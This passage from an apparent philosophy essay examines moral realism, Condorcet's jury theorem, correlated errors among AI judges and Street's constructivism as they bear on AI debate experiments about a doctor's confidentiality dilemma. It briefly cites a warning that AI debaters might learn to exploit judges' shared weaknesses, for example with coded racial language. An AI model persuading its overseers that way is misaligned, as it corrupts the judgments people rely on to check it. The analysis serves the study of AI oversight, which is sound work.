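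A similar dispute concerns the magistrate and the mob, a thought experiment in which a magistrate can prevent a deadly riot only by punishing an innocent person. People disagree about whether that would be acceptable. Robson (2022), in *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement*, argues that people's answers to such cases reveal cognitive defects, such as partiality, that ideal judges would not have. Robson also gives three reasons to expect cultures to disagree about moral cases even if realism is true and ideal judges would agree. These reasons concern the moral development of individuals and groups, and the models people rely on in moral thinking.

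This reply depends on whether partiality is a defect. A judge who wants the magistrate to protect the town because they misread the case has made a mistake. But if the judge thinks that people owe more to their own community than to strangers, calling this a defect takes a side in the moral dispute. An experimenter would have to show that the judge is inconsistent, for instance by switching which community the innocent person belongs to and seeing whether the verdict changes. A judge who openly accepts special duties to a community, and applies them the same way to everyone, would pass that test and still disagree with an impartial judge.

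In another reply, C. D. Meyers (2013) argues that people on both sides of these disputes share the same values. Rupprecht (2023), in *The Argument From Moral Disagreement*, objects that this commits realism to a convergence on values that doesn't exist. The judges in the doctor case may all value both confidentiality and preventing harm, but they can still reach different verdicts if they rank the two differently.

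### Realists who don't need agreement

Some realists deny that their view predicts agreement. McGrath (2010), in *Moral Realism without Convergence*, argues that realists are committed only to trivial claims about convergence. Enoch defends "robust realism", the view that there are objective moral truths that can't be reduced to natural facts. He sees no reason to think that any method must convince everyone of these truths. People may be unintelligent, refuse to listen, have strange ideas about evidence or let their interests mislead them, and none of that affects what is true. He also thinks Boyd and Smith make their versions of realism easier to attack by being so optimistic about disagreement.

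Some moral disagreements seem to involve no mistake on either side, which Cognitive Command rules out. Enoch answers with an example from arithmetic. Joan and John, both intelligent and careful, work through the same long calculation and get different results. Nobody has seen either make a mistake, but an observer should conclude that at least one of them has, because the calculation has only one right result. If moral questions also have only one right answer, the disagreement is itself evidence of a shortcoming, even when nobody can find any other sign of one.

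Enoch makes clear that this reply works only for someone who already accepts moral realism. That is enough for his purpose, since he is defending realism against an objection, not trying to prove it. He concedes that apparently faultless disagreement should count somewhat against realism for a reader who starts out neutral. The two cases also differ in practice, because Joan and John can check each other's work line by line and usually find the slip, whereas two judges of the doctor case may go over every argument together without finding one.

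Under this form of realism, there can be a moral truth even if judges remain persistently split over it. But such a split means that many judges are wrong and that the debate hasn't helped them notice, so this realism offers limited reassurance to someone running AI debates.

Davis also denies that we should expect people to agree on a moral question just because it has a right answer, but he is not defending realism. His argument applies to views on which moral claims can be true even though nothing independent of human responses and practices makes them true. On such views, he argues, two people could have all the relevant information, make no error of logic or attention and still disagree forever, even though at least one of them is wrong. Relativists often call such disagreements faultless and say both sides can be right, which Davis rejects.

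He calls the error in such a case a bare mistake. His example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument comparing an unwanted pregnancy that occurs despite contraception to a burglar who breaks in through a locked window. Two people might know every fact and every argument about abortion and still disagree about whether the comparison is good. Each thinks the other has misjudged it, but neither can identify the mistake without going back to the argument about abortion. Even a complete scientific description of how they both think would not settle who had misjudged it, because a scientist would first need to know which moral judgment was correct.

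If even ideal thinkers couldn't agree on who was wrong about a moral question, it is unclear what being wrong amounts to. Davis accepts that there is no deep or objective fact about who is wrong, of the kind there is in arithmetic. He argues that the rules of moral discussion still require people to present their moral beliefs as simply true, and that these rules help people coordinate. For example, a society has to either allow executions or ban them, even if its members never agree. According to Davis, Wright once held a similar view but later gave it up. If Davis is right, judges could remain divided after a debate had removed every ordinary error, and no answer key could show which of them had made the bare mistake.

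### Questions with no definite answer

A realist can also accept that some moral questions have no definite answer, since realism requires only that some have objective answers. A question might be indeterminate because a word like "harm" is vague, just as there may be no fact about exactly how many grains of sand make a heap. It might also be indeterminate because two values cannot be measured against each other. If there is no fact about how much a patient's trust matters compared with a sister's health, then perhaps neither "yes" nor "no" is definitely right.

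Indeterminacy has problems as a general explanation of moral disagreement, though. Enoch points out that if abortion is neither definitely permissible nor definitely impermissible, then people on both sides who are sure of their answer are mistaken, so the realist has two errors to explain instead of one. And if most major moral disputes are indeterminate, realism is left with few definite moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry, that the questions most likely to be vague are not the ones that competent people argue about most fiercely. Such people would probably notice that a question was vague and become less confident.

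The experiment could therefore let judges choose "there is no definite answer" as well as yes or no. If the doctor case is indeterminate, judges should choose this option more often as they hear better arguments and gain experience. If experienced judges remain confident and divided between yes and no, indeterminacy becomes a less likely explanation for their disagreement. The option would need a clear definition, or judges might choose it when they didn't know the answer.

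### Why the trend tells more than the level

A single measurement of disagreement is compatible with both moral realism and antirealism. A realist can attribute a 55 to 45 split to poor judges, and an antirealist can attribute unanimity to a shared upbringing. It is more informative to measure how disagreement changes as conditions improve. In a passage that Hassan quotes, Huemer argues that a lack of convergence over centuries would be a reason to doubt that ethics contains objective facts, and that convergence is a reason to believe it does. The online essay *science informed normativity* suggests asking how much people's normative beliefs converge or diverge as they understand the world better, instead of asking whether moral realism is true.

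A realist who expects convergence attributes disagreement to shortcomings in the debaters, the judges or their information, so disagreement should fall as these improve. Suppose researchers repeat the doctor debate with stronger debaters, and then again with judges who also have the relevant facts and training in weighing arguments. If the gap between the two groups of judges falls from 70 points to 45 and then to 20, the results support this realist's prediction. If it falls to 55 and stays there, the results count against the prediction, though Parfit could reply that moral convergence takes longer than three rounds of an experiment.

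For a fair test, researchers would have to measure improvement separately from agreement. If judges counted as better because they agreed more, the prediction would be true by definition. Researchers could rate judges and debaters on questions with known answers, such as questions about little-known science, and then look at how the same judges and debaters do on moral questions. They would also have to keep judges from influencing each other, since people can converge out of deference or a fear of standing out.

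There is little evidence yet on whether better debaters reduce disagreement between judges. The science debates run by Carro and colleagues narrowed the gap between people with true and false beliefs, but those questions had known answers. The AI judges in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* mostly kept their initial stance, which looks more like disagreement levelling off than disappearing, but the study didn't measure whether better debaters reduced it.

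The trend in disagreement tests only versions of realism that predict convergence. A plateau would count against Smith and Huemer but not against Enoch or McGrath, who never predicted that disagreement would disappear. It would also fit Davis's view that careful people eventually correct their ordinary errors and still disagree. A steady fall in disagreement would not prove realism, since Wright's antirealist can also expect moral thinking to converge as people refine it. Bernard Williams likewise thought that people might come to agree in ethics without the facts having led them to agree.

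The trend is more useful for judging the debate procedure. Enoch can defend moral truth without promising that anyone will find it, but a developer who wants to train an AI system on debate verdicts needs those verdicts to be right fairly often. If each moral question has one right answer, and judges remain as divided as before when the debaters, judges and information are better, then many judges are still wrong despite the improvements.

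## If there is one right answer, what do rates of agreement show about accuracy?

If every question has one correct yes-or-no answer that is the same for every judge, then the rate at which judges disagree limits how accurate they can be, even when nobody has an answer key.

### What disagreement rules out

In the doctor case, 55 of the 100 verdicts are right if the answer is no, and 45 are right if it is yes, so at least 45 judges are wrong either way. The share of correct verdicts on a question can't exceed the majority's share, so a panel's average accuracy over many questions can't exceed the average size of its majorities. For example, a panel that splits 90 to 10, 70 to 30 and 55 to 45 on three questions can have an average accuracy of at most about 72%.

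Now take two judges who disagree on a fraction *d* of a long list of questions. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on those questions is 50%. On the rest, they are either both right or both wrong, so their average there could be anything from 0% to 100%. Over the whole list, therefore:

*d*/2 ≤ average accuracy ≤ 1 − *d*/2

If two judges disagree on 30% of questions, their average accuracy is between 15% and 85%. One of them could still be right every time, in which case the other would be right 70% of the time.

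When there are more than two options, only the upper limit still holds, because judges who disagree can't both be right but can both be wrong. Claude and Gemini independently agreed on 53.0% of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's Reddit disputes, so if each dispute had one right verdict, their average accuracy was at most 76.5%. Exchanging arguments cut their disagreement to 11.5%, which raises the limit to about 94%. The limit would have risen just as far if one model had talked the other out of a correct verdict every time.

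The same reasoning applies to a single judge who reads each debate in both orders. If the verdict changes in a fraction *f* of cases, one of the two verdicts in each of those cases is wrong, so accuracy averaged over both orders is at most 1 − *f*/2. A flip rate of 20%, as in the doctor case, limits this average to 90%. The split between the 100 judges gives a limit below 90%, but a developer who uses only one judge can't measure that split.

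Actual accuracy can be far below the limit. In the science debates, reversing the order changed at least 40% of Gemma-3-4B's verdicts, so its accuracy over both orders could be no higher than 80%. Its actual accuracy was 47.5%. A flip rate of zero doesn't rule out any level of accuracy, since a judge who answered yes to every question would never change a verdict.

### Why agreement proves less

Suppose two judges are each right with probability *p*, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is. They are both right with probability *p*² and both wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². With only two possible answers, they agree in both cases:

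chance of agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Suppose two judges choose independently between two answers, and each is right with probability *p*. They agree about 70% of the time whether *p* is 0.82 or 0.18, so an experimenter can't tell from the rate of agreement whether the judges are usually right or usually wrong. Adding more judges doesn't help, because if every right verdict became wrong and every wrong one became right, each pair of judges would agree exactly as often as before. The experimenter needs some other reason to think that the judges do better than chance.

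The rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether judges are accurate, because judges can do worse than chance. In the science debates, people who held the false general belief were right 20% of the time beforehand, and they still did worse than chance after hearing both sides. Two independent judges who are each right 20% of the time would agree on 68% of questions, the same rate as two who are each right 80% of the time. On a moral question, nobody can look up the right answer to find out which kind of judge they have.

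The formula also works only if the judges' mistakes are unrelated. Without that assumption, an experimenter who sees 70% agreement can conclude only that the judges' average accuracy is between 15% and 85%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

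For example, if nine judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. But if each is right 30% of the time, their majority is right 10% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem requires only an answer that is correct independently of how the group decides. It doesn't require moral realism, because a standard that people in a society had already constructed and shared could supply such an answer.

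Independence is harder to get. Judges who vote in secret and never meet can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same overheated room. Judges of an AI debate all read the same transcript, so if the debater on the right side never made the best argument, none of them saw it.

Suppose again that nine judges are each right 70% of the time. In one debate out of five, all nine accept the same misleading argument and get the answer wrong. In the other four, each judge is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the rest, so each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%.

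| | Unrelated mistakes | One debate in five fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge is right | 70% | 70% |
| The majority is right | 90% | 80% |
| All nine judges agree | 4% | 44% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.05% | 45% |

The panel with shared mistakes is unanimous about eleven times as often, yet nearly half of its unanimous verdicts are wrong. More judges wouldn't help much, since even a thousand would be wrong in every misleading debate. Dietrich and List (2004) proved more generally, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

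Condorcet's theorem assumes that judges err independently. This is more plausible when the theorem is applied to each transcript separately, because differences between transcripts then no longer correlate the judges' mistakes. But the theorem also requires each judge to be right more often than not, and judges reading a misleading transcript don't meet that requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Holding several debates on the same question would give the judges new evidence, though debaters trained in the same way might leave out the same argument each time.

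### AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges read the same transcript, and developers also train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Several recent studies have measured how often they err on the same questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key for the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Between pairs of models, errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that both models fail on exactly the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation:

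effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For these nine judges, the answer is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

The majority of the nine model judges was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Unanimous answers were still more accurate than split ones, with 90.9% right when all nine agreed and 63.1% when at least one dissented from the majority.

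In a second task, which is closer to judging a debate, the models picked the better of two responses. The majority was right 92.7% of the time, but the nine judges were equivalent to only two independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, so people share errors too, but less than the models do.

When annotators were divided on the sentence task, a model that "erred" may have taken a reasonable minority view, and the same problem affects moral questions. But similar patterns appear in studies with firmer answer keys. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.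 More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered legal questions incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Models with shared misconceptions outvoted those that had the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found shared errors in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

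Choosing judges from different developers seems to reduce shared errors less than one would hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true. How often two models accept the same false claim depends on their error rates and on how correlated their errors are. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both will accept the same 0.5% if their errors are unrelated, but the same 5% if the first model makes all of the second model's errors.

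Gorbett and colleagues also used two methods to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, even after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes.

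Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The experimenter asks separately about two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges each accept both claims, they certainly share an error. In the doctor case, the experimenter could ask in one session whether the doctor may tell the sister, and in another whether telling her would be wrong. But the check catches only judges who contradict themselves, so it can't distinguish two judges who consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one from two who are right.

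Asking a single judge the question many times has the same limitation. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the cases, at least 40 of the 50 answers were the same, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Averaging many votes from one model reduces the effect of chance on the verdict but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes consistently.

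All of these studies used questions with answer keys, so none of them shows how often AI judges share errors about ethics. They do show that models from competing companies can agree on a wrong answer without communicating, and this probably happens on moral questions too.

### Whether the truth explains the agreement

Bernard Williams raised the same problem about agreement among people. He argued that in science we can hope people will converge on an answer, and that the best explanation will be that the answer represents how things are. He thought this explanation would be wrong in ethics, even if people did converge.

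David Wiggins, who expected people to converge on truths, added a similar condition, that the best explanation of the convergence must require the claim to be true. People agree that 7 + 5 = 12 because anyone who understands the numbers and adds correctly can reach no other answer. Wiggins was more hopeful than Williams that some moral claims could meet this condition. *Truth, Marks of Truth, and Conditionals* (2022) questions whether convergence is a mark of truth at all.

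The condition explains why unanimity in a misleading debate doesn't support the judges' answer. All nine judges agree because a bad argument is appealing. Their agreement would support the answer only if they were responding to whatever makes it right. In the doctor case, that might be the sister's chance of getting treatment. An experimenter could rewrite the case so that the disease is untreatable and see whether the verdicts change, but deciding that they should change already requires a moral view.

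Michael Smith's case for realism runs into this difficulty, because it treats past moral agreement as a product of good argument. Hassan replies that the causes of moral agreement often have little to do with good reasons, even when it follows an argument. A skilled speaker can win people over with a bad case. In one experiment, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer when an attractive woman made it. People may also agree because they are afraid of standing out. In a 1936 study by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room at first gave very different reports of how a spot of light seemed to move, but their reports became more alike once they had to describe the movement to the group.

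People can also come to agree without any argument. They may settle on a shared rule because having one matters more than what it is, as when a football team picks a shirt color. Rulers can reward agreement or punish dissent. Hassan mentions that Islamic states taxed non-Muslims, which gave people a financial reason to adopt their rulers' outlook, and that wealth and political advantages drew Danish nobles to Christianity.

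AI debate could also produce agreement in some of these ways if debaters learn to exploit a weakness the judges share. Irving and Askell warn in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system might, for example, learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because that sounds more convincing.

Realists can reply to Hassan with Huemer's argument that it would be a large coincidence if fear explained one part of the long movement toward liberal views, money another and political pressure a third. Hassan answers that a single non-rational process could explain the whole movement. Shaun Nichols, for example, has argued that norms are more likely to survive when they fit people's emotions. Hassan concludes that the mere possibility of such explanations undermines Smith's argument, though he applies this only to agreement among ordinary people, not among moral philosophers.

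That conclusion seems too strong, because a possible explanation may still be an unlikely one. Huemer is also right that if divergence counts against realism, convergence must count for it, which follows from the rules of probability. But the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose someone gives realism a 50% chance, and thinks moral views would converge with probability 90% if it is true and 80% if it is false, since other things also make people agree. Seeing convergence should raise their confidence in realism only to 53%, while seeing no convergence should lower it to 33%. Agreement is weaker evidence for realism when there are more ways to reach it without moral facts.

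Some philosophers would reject even the direction of this inference. In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) argues that if moral facts were independent of our minds, we should expect a lot of moral disagreement. He argues that there is not much, so moral realism is false.

The same calculation applies to a single verdict. If the judges share training data, or can all guess which answer the AI prefers, they would probably have agreed whether or not the answer was right, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is. Agreement is stronger evidence if the judges started on opposite sides, voted separately and can point to the arguments that changed their minds. Even then, a transcript that left out the best argument could have misled them all.

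## Under Humean constructivism, whose values decide which verdict is correct?

The limits on accuracy worked out so far rest on the assumption that a question has the same right answer for every judge. Under Humean constructivism, that assumption is true of some questions about the doctor and false of others, depending on whose reasons the question is about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* traces the term "constructivism" in moral theory to lectures by John Rawls in 1980. Rawls derived principles of justice from a fair bargain between free and equal people, so he took some values for granted. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) defends a more ambitious version that aims to explain all reasons without assuming any particular value. "Things are valuable ultimately because we value them, not the other way around," she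 wrote in 2012. The label "Humean" refers to David Hume, who denied that reason alone can tell people what to want.

On the definition Street gave in 2008, a fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. A person can therefore approve of something that isn't right for them, and not notice. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, quotes Street's remark that "it's easy to go wrong about one's reasons".

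### How a judgment withstands scrutiny

Street imagines two simple organisms, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Both come across a plant that is poisonous, though neither knows it. The first has a reason to leave the plant alone, and the second has a reason to eat it. Neither value is correct or incorrect in itself, because neither organism has a second value to check it against.

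Street thinks that some connections between a person's values are part of what valuing is. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on her work, reconstructs the argument using the example of a trip to Rome. Suppose someone judges that they absolutely must get to Rome right away, and knows that flying is the only way to do it. They can't also judge, with all this clearly in mind, that they have no reason whatever to board a plane. Street thinks that someone who claimed to have no such reason wouldn't really be judging that they must get to Rome, just as someone without children isn't a parent. She doesn't think they would be breaking a moral rule.

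Street then extends the point to a traveler who doesn't know that flying is the only way to get there. Judged by the traveler's own values, there is still a reason to board the plane, and according to Street that is enough for the traveler to have it.

People can be mistaken about their reasons because they have their facts wrong. The handout's example is Beth, who thinks she should eat a bowl of chili and also thinks she should live a long, healthy life. She is fatally allergic to peanuts, and the chili contains them, so her two judgments conflict. For Street, the deeper judgment determines what Beth should do. A judgment is deeper the more strongly she holds it and the more central it is to the rest of what she values. If she cares more deeply about staying alive than about eating the chili, she shouldn't eat it.

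People can also misjudge how much something matters to them. Street describes Alex, a smoker who wants to finish some projects in his seventies. He needs good health to finish them, so he may value his future health less than his own plans require, even if he knows all the risks of smoking.

The doctor could make either kind of mistake. She might keep quiet because she believes patients would stop confiding in her, when in fact few would. Or she might treat silence as sacred when she would find, on reflection, that she values it only because it protects people's health. A good debate could expose both mistakes, so under Humean constructivism a debate's verdict can be correct or incorrect.

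Under Humean constructivism, the judge's verdict doesn't make an answer right. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, discuss Street's comparison with baseball. A runner who reaches second base in time is safe because of what happened on the field and what the rules are, not because an umpire, even an ideal one, would say so. Similarly, a debate judge's verdict is evidence about what follows from someone's values, and it can be wrong.

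### Caligula and other coherent eccentrics

Street accepts that someone with strange enough values would have strange reasons. Ann, one of her examples, values counting blades of grass above everything else. A calculator would help her count, so she has reason to buy one, whether or not she realizes it. A more disturbing example, from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose goal is to inflict as much pain as possible. He has no false beliefs about the facts and his values are fully consistent, so on Street's view he has conclusive reason to torture people.

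Street also defended Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will happen on a future Tuesday. He would schedule an agonizing operation for a Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, shows how much the details of such a case matter. If the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets the operation as soon as Tuesday arrives, his earlier and later selves are in conflict, as Street pointed out. He would then be a poor example of someone with unusual but settled values.

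A moral realist would say that Caligula has missed something, even if no debater could get him to see it. Street thinks he hasn't, so on her view judges who hear a debate about what Caligula has reason to do should conclude that he has reason to torture, however much that revolts them. They may still have excellent reasons to lock him up, because those reasons depend on their own values, not his.

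Many philosophers count this result against the theory. Street can reply that people like Caligula are rare. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her view that people's reasons resemble each other because of "contingent similarities" in their values and circumstances. A panel of judges is therefore unlikely to include a coherent Caligula. But if the similarities are contingent, an experimenter can't assume that any two judges are alike enough to have the same reasons, and has to find out how similar they are.

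### The doctor's standpoint or the judge's

Under Street's Humean constructivism, a person's reasons depend on that person's own standpoint. If a judge makes a claim about what the doctor has reason to do, the doctor's values determine whether the claim is true, not the judge's. Similarly, my thinking that you must get to Rome doesn't give you a reason to board a plane. Greif notes that two people can therefore genuinely disagree about a third person's reasons. So a split panel can't be dismissed on the grounds that each judge is right by their own values.

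Experimenters could therefore ask two different questions about the doctor case. The first is "What does this doctor have most reason to do?" This question is the same for all 100 judges, and it has one answer if the doctor's standpoint settles it. In that case, if 55 judges favor silence and 45 favor telling the sister, at least 45 are wrong, as they would be under moral realism.

The pattern in the verdicts would also be a bad sign. The judges' answers to a questionnaire about their own priorities predicted 85 of the 100 verdicts, even though those priorities have no bearing on what the doctor has reason to do. The judges are probably attributing their own values to her.

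The case as written almost forces them to, because it describes the disease, the patient and the sister but not what the doctor cares about. On Street's view, nobody can answer a question about the doctor's reasons without that information. An experimenter could interview a real doctor about how she has handled confidences and what she thinks they are for, and give the interview to the debaters and the judges. The debaters would have to argue from her values, and a judge who ignored them would be making a mistake that others could point out.

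Alternatively, the experimenters could ask each judge, "What would you have most reason to do in the doctor's place, with your own values?" A judge who puts confidentiality first could be right to answer "stay silent", and one who puts preventing harm first could be right to answer "tell her". These answers don't conflict, because each is about a different person. Even the 15 judges who went against their stated priority could be right, because a questionnaire with one ranking leaves out most of what a person values.

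| Question put to the judges | Whose values settle it | Most verdicts that could be right | What it suggests if the judges' priorities predict their verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this doctor have most reason to do? | The doctor's | 55 of 100 | Judges are substituting their values for hers |
| What would you have most reason to do in her place? | Each judge's own | 100 of 100 | Judges are applying their own values, as the question asks |

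Even when judges are asked about their own reasons, some differences in their verdicts can still be errors. If the 20 judges who changed their answer when the order was reversed kept the same values, and those values settled the question, accuracy over both orders still can't exceed 90%.

The choice of question also matters for training. Suppose a developer trains an AI system on verdicts that judges gave about their own reasons, and a doctor later asks the system for advice. The system will have learned what the judges had reason to do. If the doctor's values differ from theirs, it could give her bad advice even though every verdict it was trained on was correct.

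Street's theory is about reasons, but people usually phrase moral questions in terms of right and wrong. Greif takes her to assume that anyone can restate a claim about right and wrong as a claim about reasons. Schwartz and Velasco, more cautiously, give an account of "reason" and "ought" and leave "right" and "wrong" for later. An experimenter applying Humean constructivism does best to ask about reasons directly.

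### Requirements that bind everyone

Kantian constructivists agree with Street that reasons come from the standpoint of someone who values things, but they think some moral judgments are true from every such standpoint. Christine Korsgaard, the best-known defender of the view, argues that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to Immanuel Kant's Categorical Imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. If she is right, Caligula's values are not coherent, because merely by deciding what to do he commits himself to a principle that forbids torture.

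In the doctor case, a Kantian might argue that nobody could will that everyone promise confidentiality and then break the promise whenever that seemed best, because such promises would no longer reassure anyone. If that argument works, every judge has conclusive reason to stay silent in the doctor's place, including the judges who put preventing harm first. The 45 judges who chose to tell the sister would then be wrong whether the question was about the doctor's reasons or their own.

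Korsgaard's view predicts that judges who reason well will agree about such requirements. They could still differ on matters that the Categorical Imperative doesn't settle, and real judges could disagree about what it requires. Some constructivists defend a position between Korsgaard's and Street's, on which certain reasons apply to all social beings but perhaps not to every conceivable agent. Human judges are social beings, so this position would also predict some agreement among them.

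In a 2016 paper, Street allowed that one conclusion, constructivism itself, does follow from every standpoint. Guardo sets out her argument for this, which Street calls the Darwinian Dilemma. Natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. A realist who sees no connection between that influence and independent moral truths must accept that most of our moral judgments are probably wrong, since we could have hit on the truth only by luck. A realist could answer that evolution favored ancestors who could perceive moral truths, but that is a scientific hypothesis with a simpler rival, which is that some values spread because they led people to act in ways that helped them reproduce. Street concludes that, by standards they already accept, realists should give up realism.

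Guardo objects that this clashes with her view that reasons for belief also depend on a person's standpoint. He imagines Shannon, whose values don't commit her to choosing between scientific hypotheses by their simplicity and explanatory power, so the argument from evolution gives her no reason to abandon realism. Guardo thinks the damage is small, because real-life realists accept those standards.

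The exception mattered to Street partly because it protected her from the charge that constructivism is trivial. If constructivism were true only relative to some standpoints, a realist could reply that it was false relative to theirs and remain a realist. Guardo suggests a simpler defense, that constructivism doesn't apply to itself because it is a claim about how to evaluate judgments about what people should do, not a judgment about what any particular person should do.

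None of this would make judges of the doctor case agree, because two people could both become constructivists and still have opposite reasons about the sister.

### When agreement is the warning sign

Suppose the experimenters ask the 100 judges about their own reasons, and after the debate all 100 say that they would tell the sister. A realist might welcome this agreement but worry that the judges share an error. A Humean constructivist has a further reason to worry, because half of the judges said before the debate that they put confidentiality first.

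This example assumes for simplicity that a judge's stated priority settles what that judge has reason to do. In the original results, the panel split 55 to 45 and 85 judges were right. In the unanimous panel, the 50 judges who put confidentiality first are all wrong, so only 50 are right. The unanimous panel is therefore 35 points less accurate than the almost evenly split one.

The debaters may have caused this agreement by talking judges out of their own values, or by making one value so vivid that the judges overlooked the rest. But it is also possible that the judges who put confidentiality first care about it mainly because it protects patients, and that the debate convinced them telling the sister would protect people better in this case. The two groups would then have more in common than the questionnaire showed, and their agreement would be a success.

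The experimenters could try to tell these apart by swapping the debaters' sides. If a more capable AI system argued for telling the sister in the unanimous debates, they could give that side to the weaker system and rerun the debate with new judges who have the same mix of priorities. If most of these judges choose silence, verdicts depend heavily on the debaters' skill. If nearly all still choose telling her, skill is a less likely explanation, though the judges could be deferring to an answer they think AI systems prefer.

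A more direct test is to change a fact that should matter more to one group. The experimenters could add that the doctor had explicitly promised the patient to keep the secret. They would ask each judge beforehand how much such a promise matters, and would expect it to matter most to those who put confidentiality first. If 30 of those 50 judges now choose silence, compared with 5 of the 50 who put preventing harm first, then the judges are still using their different values, which happened to support the same answer in the original case. If hardly anyone changes their verdict, even among those who had called such a promise decisive, the debate has probably led them to disregard something they cared about.

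Some agreement in existing experiments would be worth testing this way, such as the verdicts that AI models came to share after discussing Reddit disputes. GPT-4o also tended to blame the narrator under every group of personas, and it may never have fully taken on the values it was meant to represent.

### Objections to Street's view

Greif argues that Humean constructivism is relativism. On this view, what a person has reason to do depends on their standpoint, standpoints differ, and any reasons that everyone shares are shared by accident. He objects that it then makes no sense to ask whether torturing children for fun is wrong without specifying for whom. Street may not object to the label, since Guardo cites her unpublished manuscript "How to Be a Relativist about Normativity".

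For counting errors in a debate, the rule about whose standpoint applies matters more than the view's label. The correct answer about a particular doctor is the same for every judge under Street's rule, but under assessor relativism it can depend on the standards of the person assessing the claim.

Greif also argues that the theory leaves less room for error than it seems to. Suppose Alex, the smoker, admits that his plans for his seventies give him decisive reason to quit, then says "To hell with it!" and lights another cigarette. Street would say Alex is underrating his health by his own standards. But he might have come to care less about his health, in which case he is making no mistake. Greif sees nothing in the theory that could distinguish these cases. He accepts that Alex could still be wrong because of a factual error.

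A defender can reply that the difference between a mistake and a change of heart may be real even when it is hard to detect. Schwartz and Velasco stress that what a person's attitudes entail doesn't depend on what the person thinks they entail. If Alex keeps paying into a fund for a project he means to start at 70, that is some evidence he still cares about being healthy enough to do it. The problem is still serious for debate experiments, because when a judge who put confidentiality first votes to tell the sister, the experimenter can't tell from the verdict alone which of the two has happened.

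Changes of heart raise a deeper difficulty. Greif points out that if someone mistakenly abandons a value that fit well with their others, a different set of reasons follows from what remains. Applied to a debate, this means that a bad argument could make its own conclusion correct. A debater might use a misleading story to persuade a judge that confidentiality is worthless. Once the judge stops caring about it, telling the sister may really be what the judge has most reason to do. (The sequence in which a judge hears the arguments might also alter what the judge values.)

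Experimenters can guard against this by recording judges' values before the debate and checking the verdicts against them. But the theory doesn't show that the earlier values should take priority. Greif's example is a man who once belonged to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. If he had his facts right at the time and held no deeper values that counted against racism, Street's theory implies that he had no conclusive reason to leave, and that he is wrong to think now that he did. A constructivist can answer that hardly anyone's values are so uniformly bad, and that most people who leave such groups already had some concern for fairness or kindness that they were suppressing. A judge who changes sides because of such a concern has corrected a mistake.

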